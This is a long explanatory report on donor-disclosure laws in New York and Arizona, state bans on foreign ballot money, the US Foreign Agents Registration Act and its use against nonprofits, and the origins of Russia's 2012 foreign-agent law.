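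Objections have also come from outside the Republican Party. The ACLU opposed the 2010 bill because it would have covered groups that mention an official while discussing an issue. The bill's sponsors had also exempted organizations with more than 500,000 dues-paying members to overcome opposition from the National Rifle Association. This would have let the largest lobbies keep their donors private while smaller groups had to report theirs. The later bills dropped that exemption.

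### New York, Arizona and the donor-privacy acts

States have passed donor disclosure laws that Congress would not. New York adopted two rules in 2016. One required a charity that gave more than $2,500 to a social-welfare group, or 501(c)(4), that lobbied to publish the names of the charity's larger donors. The other covered social-welfare groups that spent more than $10,000 a year on public messages about the positions of elected officials, whether or not an election was near. Both would have heavily burdened movements that pair a charity with a social-welfare group.

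Citizens Union, a New York good-government organization, challenged the rules, and a federal trial judge struck them down in *Citizens Union v. Attorney General of New York* (2019). The judge found that voters' interest in knowing who pays for campaign advertising did not extend to all public debate about policy. The rule on charities was also flawed because it exposed donors who had no say in whether the charity later supported a lobbying group.

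Arizona limited its law to elections. In 2022, 72 percent of voters approved Proposition 211, the Voters' Right to Know Act, according to KJZZ's *AZ Supreme Court upholds voter-approved dark money law* (2026). The act applies to groups that spend more than $50,000 on media in statewide campaigns during an election cycle, or more than $25,000 in other campaigns. These groups must report each original source of more than $5,000 and any intermediary that passed on more than that. Each group's advertisements must also name its three largest donors.

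If the manufacturer's money had paid for a statewide campaign in Arizona, the final report would have had to name the manufacturer as well as Groups A and B. The act also lets donors keep their money out of politics. Before spending a donor's gift on campaign media, a group must tell the donor that it may do so and then wait 21 days, unless the donor consents sooner. Donors who opt out stay anonymous, and the group may use their gifts only for other work.

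The act has weaknesses for supporters of both disclosure and donor privacy. Cash donors must reveal where their money came from only if the group asks them in writing, and the Arizona Supreme Court observed that nothing expressly requires the group to ask. A group that does not ask could therefore leave the original source untraced. The act's own exemption covers donors who face a serious risk of physical harm, but not those who fear losing a job or customers. Such reprisals do count under the *Buckley* exception.

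Two conservative nonprofits, the Center for Arizona Policy and the Arizona Free Enterprise Club, and two anonymous donors sued. They relied only on the state constitution, which guarantees that every person "may freely speak, write, and publish". In June 2026, the Arizona Supreme Court refused to strike down the act as a whole. The majority declined to adopt the federal levels of scrutiny and instead asked what Arizonans understood speaking "freely" to mean when they approved the constitution in 1911. It noted that a 1901 territorial law had already required party committees to report the money they received and its sources. Three of the seven justices dissented in part.

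The court did let the challengers try to prove that the act violates their own right to free speech. The Campaign Legal Center's *Center for Arizona Policy v. Arizona Secretary of State* (2026) presents the decision as a victory for disclosure, while the Goldwater Institute's *Arizona Supreme Court Allows Donor Privacy Challenge to Proceed* (2026) emphasizes the surviving claim. Supporters of disclosure won more, because the act stays in force while the case continues. In 2025 the court also let the state house speaker and senate president proceed with a separate challenge, according to KJZZ's *AZ Supreme Court* (2025).

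About twenty other states have passed donor-privacy acts, most since 2019 and many called the Personal Privacy Protection Act. These laws generally bar state agencies from demanding a nonprofit's list of members or donors, or from releasing one they already hold. Some make a violation a crime. The acts usually exempt campaign finance reports and court orders, so their main effect is to stop agencies from compiling donor files like California's.

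### Subpoenas for donor names

Roberts had suggested in *Bonta* that California could use subpoenas when it suspected a particular charity. In 2023 New Jersey's attorney general, Matthew Platkin, served one on First Choice Women's Resource Centers, which runs five Christian pregnancy centers that oppose abortion. Platkin wanted the name, phone number, address and employer of everyone who had donated by any route except one web page. The state planned to contact a sample of donors to find out whether they had wrongly believed that the centers provided abortions, as Religion Clause's *Supreme Court* (2026) explains. No member of the public had complained about First Choice, according to McDonnell's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), an analysis for Americans United for Life, which supported the centers in court.

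First Choice sued in federal court, arguing that the demand scared off donors. The lower courts dismissed the suit as premature. Under New Jersey law, the subpoena carried no penalty until a state judge enforced it, so in their view First Choice had not yet suffered any harm. But by the time a group in this position was allowed into federal court, a state court might already have ordered it to hand over its donors' names.

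On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that First Choice could sue immediately. Several donors had said they would have been less likely to give if they had known the state might learn their identities. The Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *United States Supreme Court Decision* (2026) recounts that Justice Neil Gorsuch compared the subpoena to the sword of Damocles because the threat did harm even without being carried out. New Jersey replied that it had exempted gifts made through one web page and would keep the other names confidential, but neither point persuaded the Court. Gorsuch asked whether a promise by the attorney general to keep the membership rolls to himself would have been an answer in *NAACP v. Alabama*.

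The ruling concerns who may sue and when. Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Supreme Court Holds That Government Demands for Donor Information Can Immediately Burden* (2026) notes that the Court did not decide whether the subpoena violates the First Amendment. The case went back to the lower courts, where McDonnell expects New Jersey to have difficulty defending the subpoena. A state that had received complaints from deceived donors and asked for the names of a few of them would have a much better case. Still, the ruling matters a great deal to small organizations, which can now ask a federal judge for protection before their donors start to leave.

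Similar subpoenas soon went to groups on the other side of American politics. In September 2026 West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, issued investigative subpoenas under a consumer protection law. At least four organizations received them (NJTODAY.NEWS, *West Virginia attorney general drops subpoena of advocacy group's education fund*, 2026). Two recipients, the West Virginia Rivers Coalition and the climate group 350.org, went to federal court. McCuskey told the judge that the state would not seek donor identities (Dickerson, *McCuskey defends climate subpoenas, won't seek donor identities*, 2026). The subpoenas also demanded nearly a decade of other records, and in late October the judge temporarily blocked them (Dickerson, *Judge blocks McCuskey subpoenas of environmental groups*, 2026).

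McCuskey withdrew the two subpoenas in November and closed the investigations. The groups have not agreed to end their lawsuit. They plan to ask for a judgment in their favor, according to *McCuskey withdraws climate subpoenas, but lawsuit remains* (Dickerson, 2026). One reason to seek one is that a withdrawal leaves the state free to try again. The attorney general's office also dropped its subpoena to a third group, the West Virginia Citizen Action Education Fund, after negotiations whose terms the fund did not disclose.

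Both left and right have tried to identify their opponents' funders. Democratic attorneys general pursued the Koch network and the pregnancy centers, and a Republican pursued the climate groups. Private campaigners have used disclosure the same way. In 2008 the group Accountable America took names from campaign finance reports and wrote to nearly 10,000 conservative donors, warning that it might publicize them if they kept giving. Smith, in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, quotes a New York Times report that the group hoped for "a chilling effect that will dry up contributions". On the right, Americans for Public Trust built the database that traces foreign donations, mostly to liberal causes.

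Groups that receive such demands have also supported one another. The ACLU supported First Choice despite their opposite views on abortion. The U.S. Supreme Court docket for *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Platkin* (2025) lists briefs from the gun-rights group Second Amendment Foundation, a legal project for animal activists, and Annunciation House, a Catholic migrant shelter that Texas's Republican attorney general had tried to close.

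### Bans on foreign money

Legislatures have banned some foreign donations instead of only requiring their disclosure. Federal law bars foreign nationals from giving or spending money in connection with any federal, state or local election. Congress introduced the ban in 1966 as an amendment to FARA. It first applied to agents of foreign principals, and Congress later extended it to foreign nationals in general, except lawful permanent residents.

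*Bluman v. FEC* (2011) is the leading case on the ban. Benjamin Bluman was a Canadian lawyer working in New York on a temporary visa. He wanted to donate to candidates and hand out flyers in Central Park supporting President Obama's re-election. A three-judge federal court ruled against him and his co-plaintiff, a doctor. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote that a country may exclude foreign citizens from its process of self-government, which includes paying to influence how people vote. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 2012 without an opinion.

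Kavanaugh limited the ruling by leaving open whether Congress could extend the ban to green-card holders. He also read the statute as allowing foreigners to speak about issues, as long as they did not call for a candidate's election or defeat. Under that reading, a Canadian could pay for an advertisement arguing that a senator's farm bill would harm rivers, but not for one urging people to vote against the senator.

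Ballot measures fall between these two activities, because people vote on an issue. In 2021 the Federal Election Commission declined to apply the ban to them, in a case about an Australian mining company and a Montana measure on mine pollution. That left any prohibition to the states. Maine's voters adopted one in 2023, after Hydro-Québec, a utility owned by Quebec's government, had spent millions on a referendum about a power line. The Maine law also covered companies as little as 5 percent owned by a foreign government. In July 2025 a federal appeals court left an injunction against the law in place, because the law would have silenced American companies over small foreign holdings.

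In 2024 Ohio made it a crime for foreign nationals to give money for or against a ballot measure. Voters had added abortion rights to the state constitution the year before, and Republicans said that foreign money had unduly influenced the result, as Bloomberg Government's *Ohio Can Bar Foreign Nationals' Campaign Giving* (2025) notes. The usual example of a foreign donor was Hansjörg Wyss, a Swiss billionaire living in Wyoming. His organizations have given more than $200 million to the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a liberal 501(c)(4) group in Washington that finances many ballot campaigns.

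Ohio's ban on foreign nationals donating to ballot campaigns covers green-card holders, whom federal law allows to donate. District Judge Michael Watson blocked it, ruling that it violated their free speech (ABC News, *Judge blocks Ohio law banning foreign nationals from donating to ballot campaigns*). The Sixth Circuit suspended his order in October 2024 and threw it out by a 2–1 vote in September 2025 (*OPAWL—Building AAPI Feminist Leadership v. Yost*, 2025). The challengers dropped the lawsuit that November (Downs, *Ohio Secretary of State Strikes Blow to Foreign Election Influence*, 2025), so the law stands. Ohio's secretary of state, Frank LaRose, said that foreign money would not be used to "hijack our state constitution again" (Herald-Star, *Ohio's law to ban foreign money stands*, 2025).

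Brown (2025) objected in *Constitutional common sense absent in 6th Circuit's HB 1 ruling* that Ohio now criminalizes speech on ballot issues by permanent residents and some nonprofits. This is the most troubling part of the law because a permanent resident, unlike a donor abroad, may have lived in Ohio for thirty years and paid the taxes that a ballot measure would raise.

Other states have followed, including Kentucky, Missouri and Kansas. Arizona's Proposition 144, which the state's supreme court cleared for the November 2026 ballot, would restrict foreign spending as part of a larger package of election changes (Fischer, 2026, *AZ Supreme Court keeps election law initiative on the ballot*).

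The 2025 Kansas law applies to campaigns over state constitutional amendments and covers foreign money that has passed through American organizations. Donors to these campaigns must certify that they have not accepted more than $100,000 in total from foreign nationals during the previous four years. A US foundation that took $150,000 from a Swiss donor for malaria research could therefore be barred from giving $5,000 of its American money to a Kansas campaign. Kansans for Constitutional Freedom, an abortion-rights group that helped defeat an anti-abortion amendment in 2022, challenged the law in federal court.

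## The US Foreign Agents Registration Act and nonprofits

Unlike the bans in Ohio and Kansas, FARA lets an American group take foreign money and campaign with it, as long as the group registers when it acts as a foreign party's agent. Congress passed the act to counter Nazi propaganda, but the wording is broad enough to cover much ordinary cooperation between charities in different countries.

### Who must register

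The act calls the foreign party a foreign principal. The Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists foreign governments, foreign political parties, any organization with its headquarters abroad, and almost anyone outside the United States, so a private foundation in Copenhagen and a retired teacher in Toronto are both foreign principals. For individuals, residence matters more than nationality. Hansjörg Wyss, the Swiss donor at the center of Ohio's debate, lives in Wyoming, so he is not outside the country. Neville Roy Singham, an American who lives in China and funds left-wing groups, probably is a foreign principal, because the act excludes US citizens abroad only if their permanent home is in the United States.

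The next element is agency, which the Department of Justice's *FARA Index and Act* defines as working as a foreign principal's representative or employee, or acting in any other capacity at its "order, request, or under the direction or control". No contract or payment is necessary. Read literally, "request" would cover an American who writes to a senator because a foreign charity's newsletter asked its readers to.

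The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, rejected a broad reading of "request" in *Attorney General v. Irish Northern Aid Committee* (1982). The committee raised money in the US for the families of imprisoned Irish republicans. It had registered, but the government sued to make it name the Irish Republican Army as its foreign principal. The judges held that a "request" falls between a command and a plea. A general appeal does not turn everyone who responds into an agent. The word applies when a foreign principal asks a particular person, or a small and identifiable group, to do something specific. The committee still lost, but the narrower reading has helped others.

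If a Danish foundation publishes an article urging Americans to oppose a pipeline, readers who then call Congress are not its agents. But if the foundation's director asks an American grantee to brief two named senators before a vote, and the grantee does so, the grantee probably is an agent. The Justice Department has described what it looks for as "tasking", according to Covington's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act (“FARA”)* (2026). Caplin & Drysdale cite a ruling about a newspaper, *The Irish People*, in which shared staff, shared premises and similar views did not establish agency.

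A person can also become a foreign agent through an intermediary. The act covers anyone who acts at the request of a person whose activities a foreign principal finances "in whole or in major part". If a London foundation pays 80 percent of an American charity's budget, and the charity asks a consultant to brief members of Congress, the consultant could be a foreign agent without ever dealing with the foundation. The charity itself becomes an agent only if it acts at the foundation's request or direction, not merely by taking its money. The act does not define "major part", but its reference to "any" of the intermediary's activities suggests that one foreign-funded project might be enough.

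Agents must register only if they do certain kinds of work in the United States. The broadest category is "political activities", meaning any attempt to influence federal officials or any section of the public on US policy or on a foreign government's interests. A policy report, a conference or a single meeting can qualify, since the act sets no minimum amount of activity. The other categories are public relations and political consulting, raising or distributing money for a foreign principal, and representing the principal before federal officials.

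### The exemptions

This definition is so broad that it would cover tens of thousands of people if the act had no exemptions. The agent has to prove that an exemption applies.

| Exemption | What it covers | Limits for an advocacy group |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Private, nonpolitical work that furthers a foreign party's trade | Excludes attempts to influence policy |
| "Other activities" | Work, including political work, that does not mainly serve a foreign interest | Excludes work that a foreign government directs, or that directly promotes its interests |
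| Academic | Religious, scholarly and scientific work, and the fine arts | Excludes anyone who also engages in political activities for the foreign principal |
| LDA | Lobbying for a private foreign principal by someone who registers under the Lobbying Disclosure Act | Excludes work that mainly benefits a foreign government |

The academic exemption is less useful to think tanks than it sounds, because a study that recommends a policy change can count as political. In March 2026, Caplin & Drysdale warned on its website, FARA.us, that a nonprofit that registers under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) only for its own lobbying probably cannot rely on that registration to exempt its work for a foreign funder from FARA.

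Most nonprofits with foreign partners have relied on FARA's exemption for "other activities". The Justice Department's rules describe the exemption in terms of foreign corporations and their business. But Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach* explains that for two decades the department also let it cover political work for private foreign nonprofits, provided that no foreign government had a clear connection to the work.

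### Registration, labels and penalties

A group that becomes an agent must register within ten days and may not start work until it has. It pays $305 for each foreign principal when it registers, and again with each report it files every six months. Employees who work on the foreign principal's behalf must file their own forms, unless their work is clerical. The group must send the Justice Department its leaflets and posts within 48 hours of distributing them. It must also keep records for inspection, including the names and addresses of the people it sent the material to. For a campaign with a large mailing list, the record-keeping rule may be the most intrusive requirement.

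Each item must carry a label saying that the registrant distributes it on behalf of the named foreign principal and that the Department of Justice has more information. The label does not contain the words "foreign agent". The act's term for the material mattered more before 1995, when it was "political propaganda".

Barry Keene, a California state senator, challenged FARA's use of the term "political propaganda" in *Meese v. Keene* (1987). He wanted to show three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain that the Justice Department had classified that way, but feared that showing them would damage his reputation. The Supreme Court accepted that this fear gave him the right to sue, but ruled against him 5 to 3. The majority considered the act's definition of propaganda neutral and pointed out that Keene could still show the films and explain the label to his audience. Justice Harry Blackmun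 argued in dissent that audiences would hear the word's ordinary, insulting meaning. Congress later replaced the term with "informational materials", but the decision still makes it hard to argue that a FARA label violates the First Amendment.

A willful violation of the act carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Lesser violations carry up to six months. The Justice Department can also ask a court to order someone to register. But in 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington held that the department could not force the businessman Steve Wynn to register for alleged lobbying on China's behalf, because any such relationship had already ended.

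### The prosecution of W. E. B. Du Bois

Du Bois chaired the Peace Information Center, which he and other activists founded in April 1950 to campaign against nuclear weapons. The center circulated the Stockholm Peace Appeal, a call for an absolute ban on atomic weapons. More than 2.5 million people in the US signed it, according to FARA.us' *A Look Back*. The appeal came from an international peace committee that American officials regarded as part of a Soviet propaganda effort.

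The Justice Department wrote to the center demanding that it register as the committee's "publicity agent". The center's executive secretary, Abbott Simon, answered that it was an American organization responsible only to itself. Du Bois then asked the attorney general for a meeting but received no reply. The center closed in October 1950, after six months of work. The following February a grand jury indicted it anyway, along with Du Bois, then 82, and four other officers. Each of the five faced up to five years in prison.

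At the trial in November 1951, prosecutors argued that a foreign principal did not have to know that it had an agent. On that theory, anyone who chose to reprint a foreign manifesto could have been a foreign agent. The judge dismissed the case after the government presented its evidence. By then the press had widely portrayed the defendants as Soviet sympathizers.

Congress amended the act in 1966 to require a clearer relationship between agent and principal. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Rep. No. 89-1470* (1966) describes the amendments' aim as focusing the act on people who try to influence government policy through political activities. Under the present test, Du Bois would have had a good defense because the Stockholm appeal was addressed to the whole world, though evidence that the committee had specifically asked the center to collect signatures could have defeated that defense.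 The amendments still would not have saved the center, which closed long before any court examined the evidence.

### Enforcement since 1966

Prosecutors brought only seven criminal FARA cases from 1966 to 2015. The Justice Department's inspector general reported this figure in 2016 and suggested that enforcement was too lax. The department has since brought several dozen criminal charges under the act, by Covington's count.

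Few of the recent defendants resemble the Peace Information Center. The cases in Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* involve people such as a congressman, an aide to two New York governors and a CIA contractor. Sue Terry, a former CIA analyst who later worked at think tanks, comes closest to the nonprofit world. Prosecutors say a South Korean intelligence officer directed the policy positions Terry took in articles and media appearances. Terry has moved to dismiss the indictment. Law360's *Ex-CIA Analyst Loses Bid To Bar FBI Interview In FARA Case* reports that a judge refused in 2026 to exclude Terry's statements to the FBI.

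In February 2025, on her first day as attorney general, Pam Bondi issued a memo telling prosecutors to limit criminal FARA charges to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage" by foreign governments. She also disbanded the FBI task force that had supplied many of the cases. Prosecutors cited the memo when they dropped the foreign-agent charges against Representative Henry Cuellar. They continued with most of the other foreign-agent cases, and in 2026 a jury convicted David Rivera, a former congressman from Florida, of FARA violations.

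President Trump reversed much of this emphasis in September 2025 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), on domestic terrorism and organized political violence. It directs the FBI-led terrorism task forces to investigate possible FARA violations by nongovernmental organizations, Americans living abroad, and Americans with close ties to foreign governments, foundations or "influence networks". Terrorism investigators normally have no part in enforcing a registration law. Bondi's December 2025 directive on carrying out the memorandum did not mention FARA. FARA.us nevertheless advises nonprofits to take the memorandum seriously, because prosecutors could later use it to pursue FARA cases on a large scale. In September 2026, under Bondi's successor, Todd Blanche, the department issued a public reminder of the penalties for unregistered agents.

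### The withdrawn opinions and the proposed rule

An organization that is unsure whether it must register under the Act can pay $96 for an advisory opinion from the Justice Department. In October 2025 the department posted 17 recent opinions on its website, several of them about nonprofits. It removed them less than a week later, but law firms had already read them.

In October 2024, the Justice Department said that an American who planned to advocate in the US for a foreign environmental group had to register under the act. The group wanted tighter sanctions on a country's fossil fuels and more aid for its renewable energy. The advocate argued that the main beneficiaries would be that country's people and the world as a whole. The department rejected this argument because the work would serve American interests only incidentally. It also thought that a foreign government stood to benefit.

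Another opinion concerned an American nonprofit that was organizing a conference abroad with a foreign research institute. The nonprofit had agreed with the institute to pay the travel costs of American policymakers and journalists. The department concluded that the nonprofit would be distributing things of value in the institute's interest, so it had to register. Morrison Foerster considers it striking that these payments alone could require registration, even though the nonprofit was using its own money for what it saw as its own project.

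In a June 2025 opinion, the Justice Department reached the opposite result for an American nonprofit whose founders had set it up to carry on a foreign organization's mission in the US, and over which that organization kept some control. The department found that the nonprofit was acting as the organization's agent and engaging in political activities, but exempted it because its work dealt entirely with conduct and harms in the United States. An American group with foreign partners therefore has a better chance of an exemption if it works on American problems, even when its partners share its goals.

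These opinions largely follow a rule that the Department of Justice proposed in January 2025 but has not adopted. *Amending and Clarifying Foreign Agents Registration Act Regulations* would change the scope of several exemptions. For the "other activities" exemption, officials would weigh all the circumstances to decide whether foreign or domestic interests predominate. Under the old approach, a nonprofit working with a private Swiss charity usually didn't have to worry about registering once it had established that no government was involved. Under the proposed test, the charity's own interests could weigh against exempting the nonprofit.

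In August 2026 the department said it was considering a final rule with "many, but not all" of these proposals. Covington reports that the department expects the rule to make exemptions easier for corporations and law firms to use, but the announcement contained no similar promise to nonprofits and no date for the rule. By early December there was no sign that the department had issued it.

### Letters from Congress

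Members of Congress cannot enforce FARA, but they often write to the Justice Department asking it to investigate organizations. *FARA Congressional Investigations Impacting Nonprofits*, a tracker from the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, lists about 40 such letters since 2018, along with several committee investigations. Some concern state broadcasters and former officials. A large share, nearly all written by Republicans, concern environmental or antiwar groups.

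The House Natural Resources Committee began its inquiries into nonprofits in June 2018 with the Natural Resources Defense Council, then turned to the Center for Biological Diversity, the World Resources Institute and Earthjustice. In 2020 Representative Liz Cheney asked for an investigation of environmental groups because she believed their opposition to fracking served the interests of Russia and China. The committee resumed its inquiries in 2023 with letters to the League of Conservation Voters and the antiwar group Code Pink. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz took the same approach to AI policy when he asked about the British Centre for the Governance of AI.

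Singham appears in at least eight of the letters. Senators Lindsey Graham and Marco Rubio asked the department to investigate 18 nonprofits that had allegedly taken his money. Senator Tom Cotton later singled out Code Pink, which reportedly gets about a quarter of its funding from Singham, and said its positions on China had changed after the funding started. If true, that would be reasonable grounds for suspicion, but it would not prove agency, because a donor may choose a group whose views are already changing, and a group may try to please a donor who has asked for nothing.

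The lawyers at FARA.us doubt that these letters achieve much. They write that similar letters and hearings have been regular since 2016, with "little or no discernable impact" on how the Justice Department interprets or enforces the law. Their judgment is more credible because they sell advice on FARA and have no obvious reason to play down the danger.

The record on independent nonprofits mostly supports them. The 2018 investigation ended when Democrats took over the committee the next year. In 2020 the head of the Environmental Protection Agency promised to refer a complaint about environmental groups to the Justice Department's FARA unit, and the tracker lists no charge afterward. Cotton himself complained in 2026 that the department had yet to charge any organization in Singham's network under FARA.

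The claim is weaker where a foreign state is more directly involved. Members of Congress wrote letters about Chinese state media and Al Jazeera in early 2018. The department told two Chinese outlets, Xinhua and CGTN, to register later that year, and told Al Jazeera's channel AJ+ to do so in 2020. Senator Robert Menendez asked for an investigation of Rivera's work relating to Venezuela in May 2020, six years before the jury convicted him. The letters may have had little influence, since the department had other reasons to look at state media, and a lawsuit had already made Rivera's Venezuelan contract public. But these cases show that action sometimes follows a request from Congress.

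The FARA unit keeps its investigations confidential, so it can send a group a letter of inquiry that the public never hears about. A letter from Congress can also harm a group, even if prosecutors ignore it. In February 2026 the House Ways and Means Committee accused BreakThrough News, a media nonprofit with ties to Singham, of producing content that "aligns with" Chinese Communist Party rhetoric, and demanded information about its income, grantees and foreign connections. A small organization needs a lawyer to answer such a letter, and its donors can read the accusation online.

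### The request to investigate 150 grantees

That same month, 19 Republican state attorneys general went much further than any letter from Congress. In the Montana Department of Justice's *Letter to DOJ re* (2026), they asked the US Department of Justice to investigate more than 150 American nonprofits that had received nearly $2 billion over a decade from five foundations in Britain, Switzerland and Denmark. Their list, taken from a report by Americans for Public Trust, includes climate campaigners, regranting organizations and the Carter Center, founded by former president Jimmy Carter. West Virginia's JB McCuskey, who later issued the subpoenas to environmental groups, also signed the letter.

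The attorneys general had to show more than payments, because FARA applies only to agents of a foreign principal. They cited the way the foundations administer grants as evidence of agency. The Oak Foundation in Switzerland visits applicants and signs a letter with each grantee about the terms of the grant. Denmark's KR Foundation requires progress reports, withholds the last tenth of the money until it approves the final report, and reserves the right to send its own consultants. The attorneys general concluded that every grantee of all five foundations was a foreign agent.

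They had some support for this. In a 2021 advisory opinion, the department had found an agency relationship where a nonprofit's contract required it to carry out detailed tasks for a foreign funder's benefit and submit narrative progress reports. One KR grant also looks much more like a commission than general support. It provided over $300,000 for a campaign called Stop the Money Pipeline to advance climate-related financial regulation and oppose its critics in the US.

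However, the letter is weak as an argument about 150 organizations. Almost every large foundation asks for reports and accounts, so if this evidence were enough, nearly anyone with a substantial foreign grant would be an agent. The attorneys general relied mostly on the foundations' published policies and assumed that each grant had followed them. Oak, for instance, could visit a charity to check its accounts without telling it what to lobby for. The letter also dismisses FARA's exemptions in a single sentence, although the June 2025 opinion suggests that a nonprofit working on American power plants would have a serious claim to an exemption. Each grant would have to be examined individually, and some might well require registration.

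### The FRONT Act and the state laws

Congress could avoid the difficulty of proving agency by basing registration on foreign funding. The Foreign Registration Obligations for Nonprofit Transparency (FRONT) Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would extend FARA registration to some tax-exempt groups that take money from a "foreign country of concern". Wiley's *Congressional Spotlight on FARA* (2026) describes it as one of several proposals to tighten the act, most of which had made little progress by February 2026. The bill would cover fewer countries than FARA but more conduct. A research group that accepted a Chinese grant for work on crop diseases could have to register even if nobody in China had asked it to influence anyone.

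The Senate passed a milder bill at the end of 2025 and sent it to the House. It would require lobbyists who register under the LDA to say whether they are using that registration to avoid FARA.

States have moved faster. Texas, Nebraska, Louisiana, Arkansas and Oklahoma enacted versions of FARA in 2025, according to Covington's blog, Inside Political Law. Most of these "baby FARA" laws, as lawyers call them, apply only to work on behalf of countries that the US regards as adversaries, such as China, Russia and Iran, so a grant from Denmark would usually fall outside them. But they generally leave out FARA's exemptions, so a university institute that runs a joint program with a Chinese partner might be exempt from federal registration and still have to register with a state. The requirements differ between states, so a group active in several has to check each law.

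### Nonprofits as cover for foreign governments

Supporters of stricter enforcement argue that hostile states use independent groups to disguise their influence. At a House hearing in early 2026, witnesses testified that China and other adversaries exploit gaps in regulation to fund influential American nonprofits, which advance foreign aims while exempt from tax. The witnesses wanted FARA enforced against nonprofits more often.

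The best evidence that this happens comes from a prosecution under a different law, Section 951 of the federal criminal code. That law makes it a crime to act in the US under the direction or control of a foreign government without first notifying the attorney general. Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026) explains that it covers only agents of foreign governments and officials, and that prosecutors generally use it for espionage or other clandestine work. In November 2026, for example, a grand jury indicted a man accused of secretly watching a technology and defense company in Silicon Valley, according to the Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026).

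Prosecutors also used section 951 against political activists. Omali Yeshitela founded the African People's Socialist Party in Florida in 1972. In 2015 he accepted a free trip to Moscow from Aleksandr Ionov, who ran the Anti-Globalization Movement of Russia and worked with officers of the Russian security service. Over the next seven years, Ionov asked the party for a petition to the United Nations accusing the US of genocide, a tour of demonstrations, and statements supporting Russia's Olympic team and its invasion of Ukraine. He pledged $12,000 for the tour and sent $7,000. Yeshitela told party members that Ionov's group was an instrument of the Russian government and that "this does not disturb us".

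In 2024 a jury convicted Yeshitela, two colleagues and a former member, Augustus Romain, of conspiring to violate section 951, but acquitted the three party members of the violation itself. They received probation and community service. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Political activists seek landmark free speech ruling in novel case* (2026) reports that they appealed, hoping for a landmark free-speech ruling. The defendants said they had held these views before meeting Ionov and were his allies, not his agents.

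The Eleventh Circuit upheld the convictions in August 2026. In *United States v. Romain*, Chief Judge William Pryor (2026) reasoned that section 951 applies regardless of what an agent says, and that the activists could lawfully have said the same things after notifying the attorney general. Their shared beliefs gave them a motive to follow Ionov but were no defense. He read "direction" to mean something as loose as "guidance", and held that prosecutors did not have to prove that the defendants knew they had a duty to notify.

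Civil-liberties advocates can accept that Ionov was running a covert operation and still worry about this reasoning. A foreign contact who suggests an event, pays for part of it and asks for photographs afterward behaves much like an ordinary partner organization. Ionov was different because he worked for the Russian state and Yeshitela knew it. FARA also uses the word "direction", but its foreign principals include private foundations. If courts read the word the same way in FARA, grantees that a foundation guided closely could become foreign agents. FARA offers some protection that section 951 does not, since only a willful violation can lead to its five-year sentence.

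Critics also worry about who becomes a target. Mayer Brown noted that the statute's breadth can make it appealing to officials for use against anyone whose foreign ties they dislike. A group's goals and politics have no bearing on whether it is a foreign agent, but NSPM-7 treats FARA as a tool against groups that the administration associates with political violence, and the attorneys general described the climate groups' goals as "extreme" throughout their letter.

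The case against Yeshitela also weakens the argument that hostile states can exploit a gap in the law. Investigators searched the conspirators' online accounts and obtained the messages in which Ionov made his requests and reported back to Russian intelligence. Prosecutors won convictions under a law that covers only people acting for foreign governments. Requiring every American grantee of a European foundation to register would have added thousands of filings without revealing those messages.

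## Russia: from a register of funded groups to a ban on public life

Russia's foreign-agent law began in 2012 as a rule for nonprofits that received foreign money, and the government defended it as similar to FARA. Ten years later, officials could list anyone they considered under foreign influence, even someone who had received no money. By then a listed person could no longer hold public office, teach in a state school or organize a demonstration.

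### The law of 2012

The fullest record of the law's early years is the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) judgment in *Case of Ecodefence and Others v. Russia* (2022). The ECtHR is a Council of Europe court, and its judgments bound Russia while it was a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

The 2012 law required a Russian nonprofit to register as a foreign agent if it received any money or property from a foreign source and engaged in "political activity", defined as taking part in political actions to influence state decisions and public opinion. The law excluded work in science, culture, healthcare, charity and the protection of plants and animals. It covered political activity "including" work in the funder's interests, so a group that met both conditions was a foreign agent even if it ignored its funder's wishes.

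A registered group had to label its publications, report on its spending every three months and pay for a yearly audit. According to one estimate before the court, these requirements cost a group about 273,000 rubles a year more than other nonprofits paid. Failing to register or omitting the label carried a fine of 300,000 to 500,000 rubles. The minimum fine was almost five years' pay at the 2013 minimum wage. "Maliciously" avoiding registration could lead to two years in prison.

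Since Stalin's time, Russians have associated the word "agent" with spies and saboteurs. The government told the ECtHR that this was an outdated Soviet stereotype. But it had strongly objected when the court gave Russia's legal representative the usual title of "Agent", and the court had agreed to drop the word. In a December 2016 survey, 60 percent of Russians had negative associations with "foreign agent" and 3 percent had positive ones. Some homeless people refused shelter from a charity because they did not want help from foreign agents.

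Officials justified the law as a way for the public to oversee foreign-funded political work, and the organizations that sued accepted that this was a legitimate aim. But Russian nonprofits had filed annual reports since 2006, which were available online and had a separate section on foreign funding. The new law required the same information more often. The "foreign agent" label did make foreign funding visible to readers who would never have looked up a report, but it also falsely implied that groups acted on instructions from abroad, even when they took none.

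### Registration without consent

Few groups registered voluntarily. Prosecutors and justice officials inspected nonprofits, demanded years of documents and fined those that had not registered. Some of the groups and their directors challenged the law in Russia's Constitutional Court, which upheld it on April 8, 2014. The court held that the amount and form of foreign funding made no difference, and that the term "foreign agent" did not suggest a threat to the state.

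The ruling did set some limits. Money that a group refused and sent back did not count as foreign funding. Members could take part in politics on their own behalf without making their organization an agent. Work in an excluded field such as healthcare stayed excluded even if it aimed to change policy. The court also struck down the minimum fines because they prevented judges from considering what a group could afford.

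Two months later, on June 4, 2014, an amendment let the Justice Ministry put organizations on the register without their consent. A group could no longer stay off the list by refusing to register, even if it disagreed with the ministry's reading of the law.

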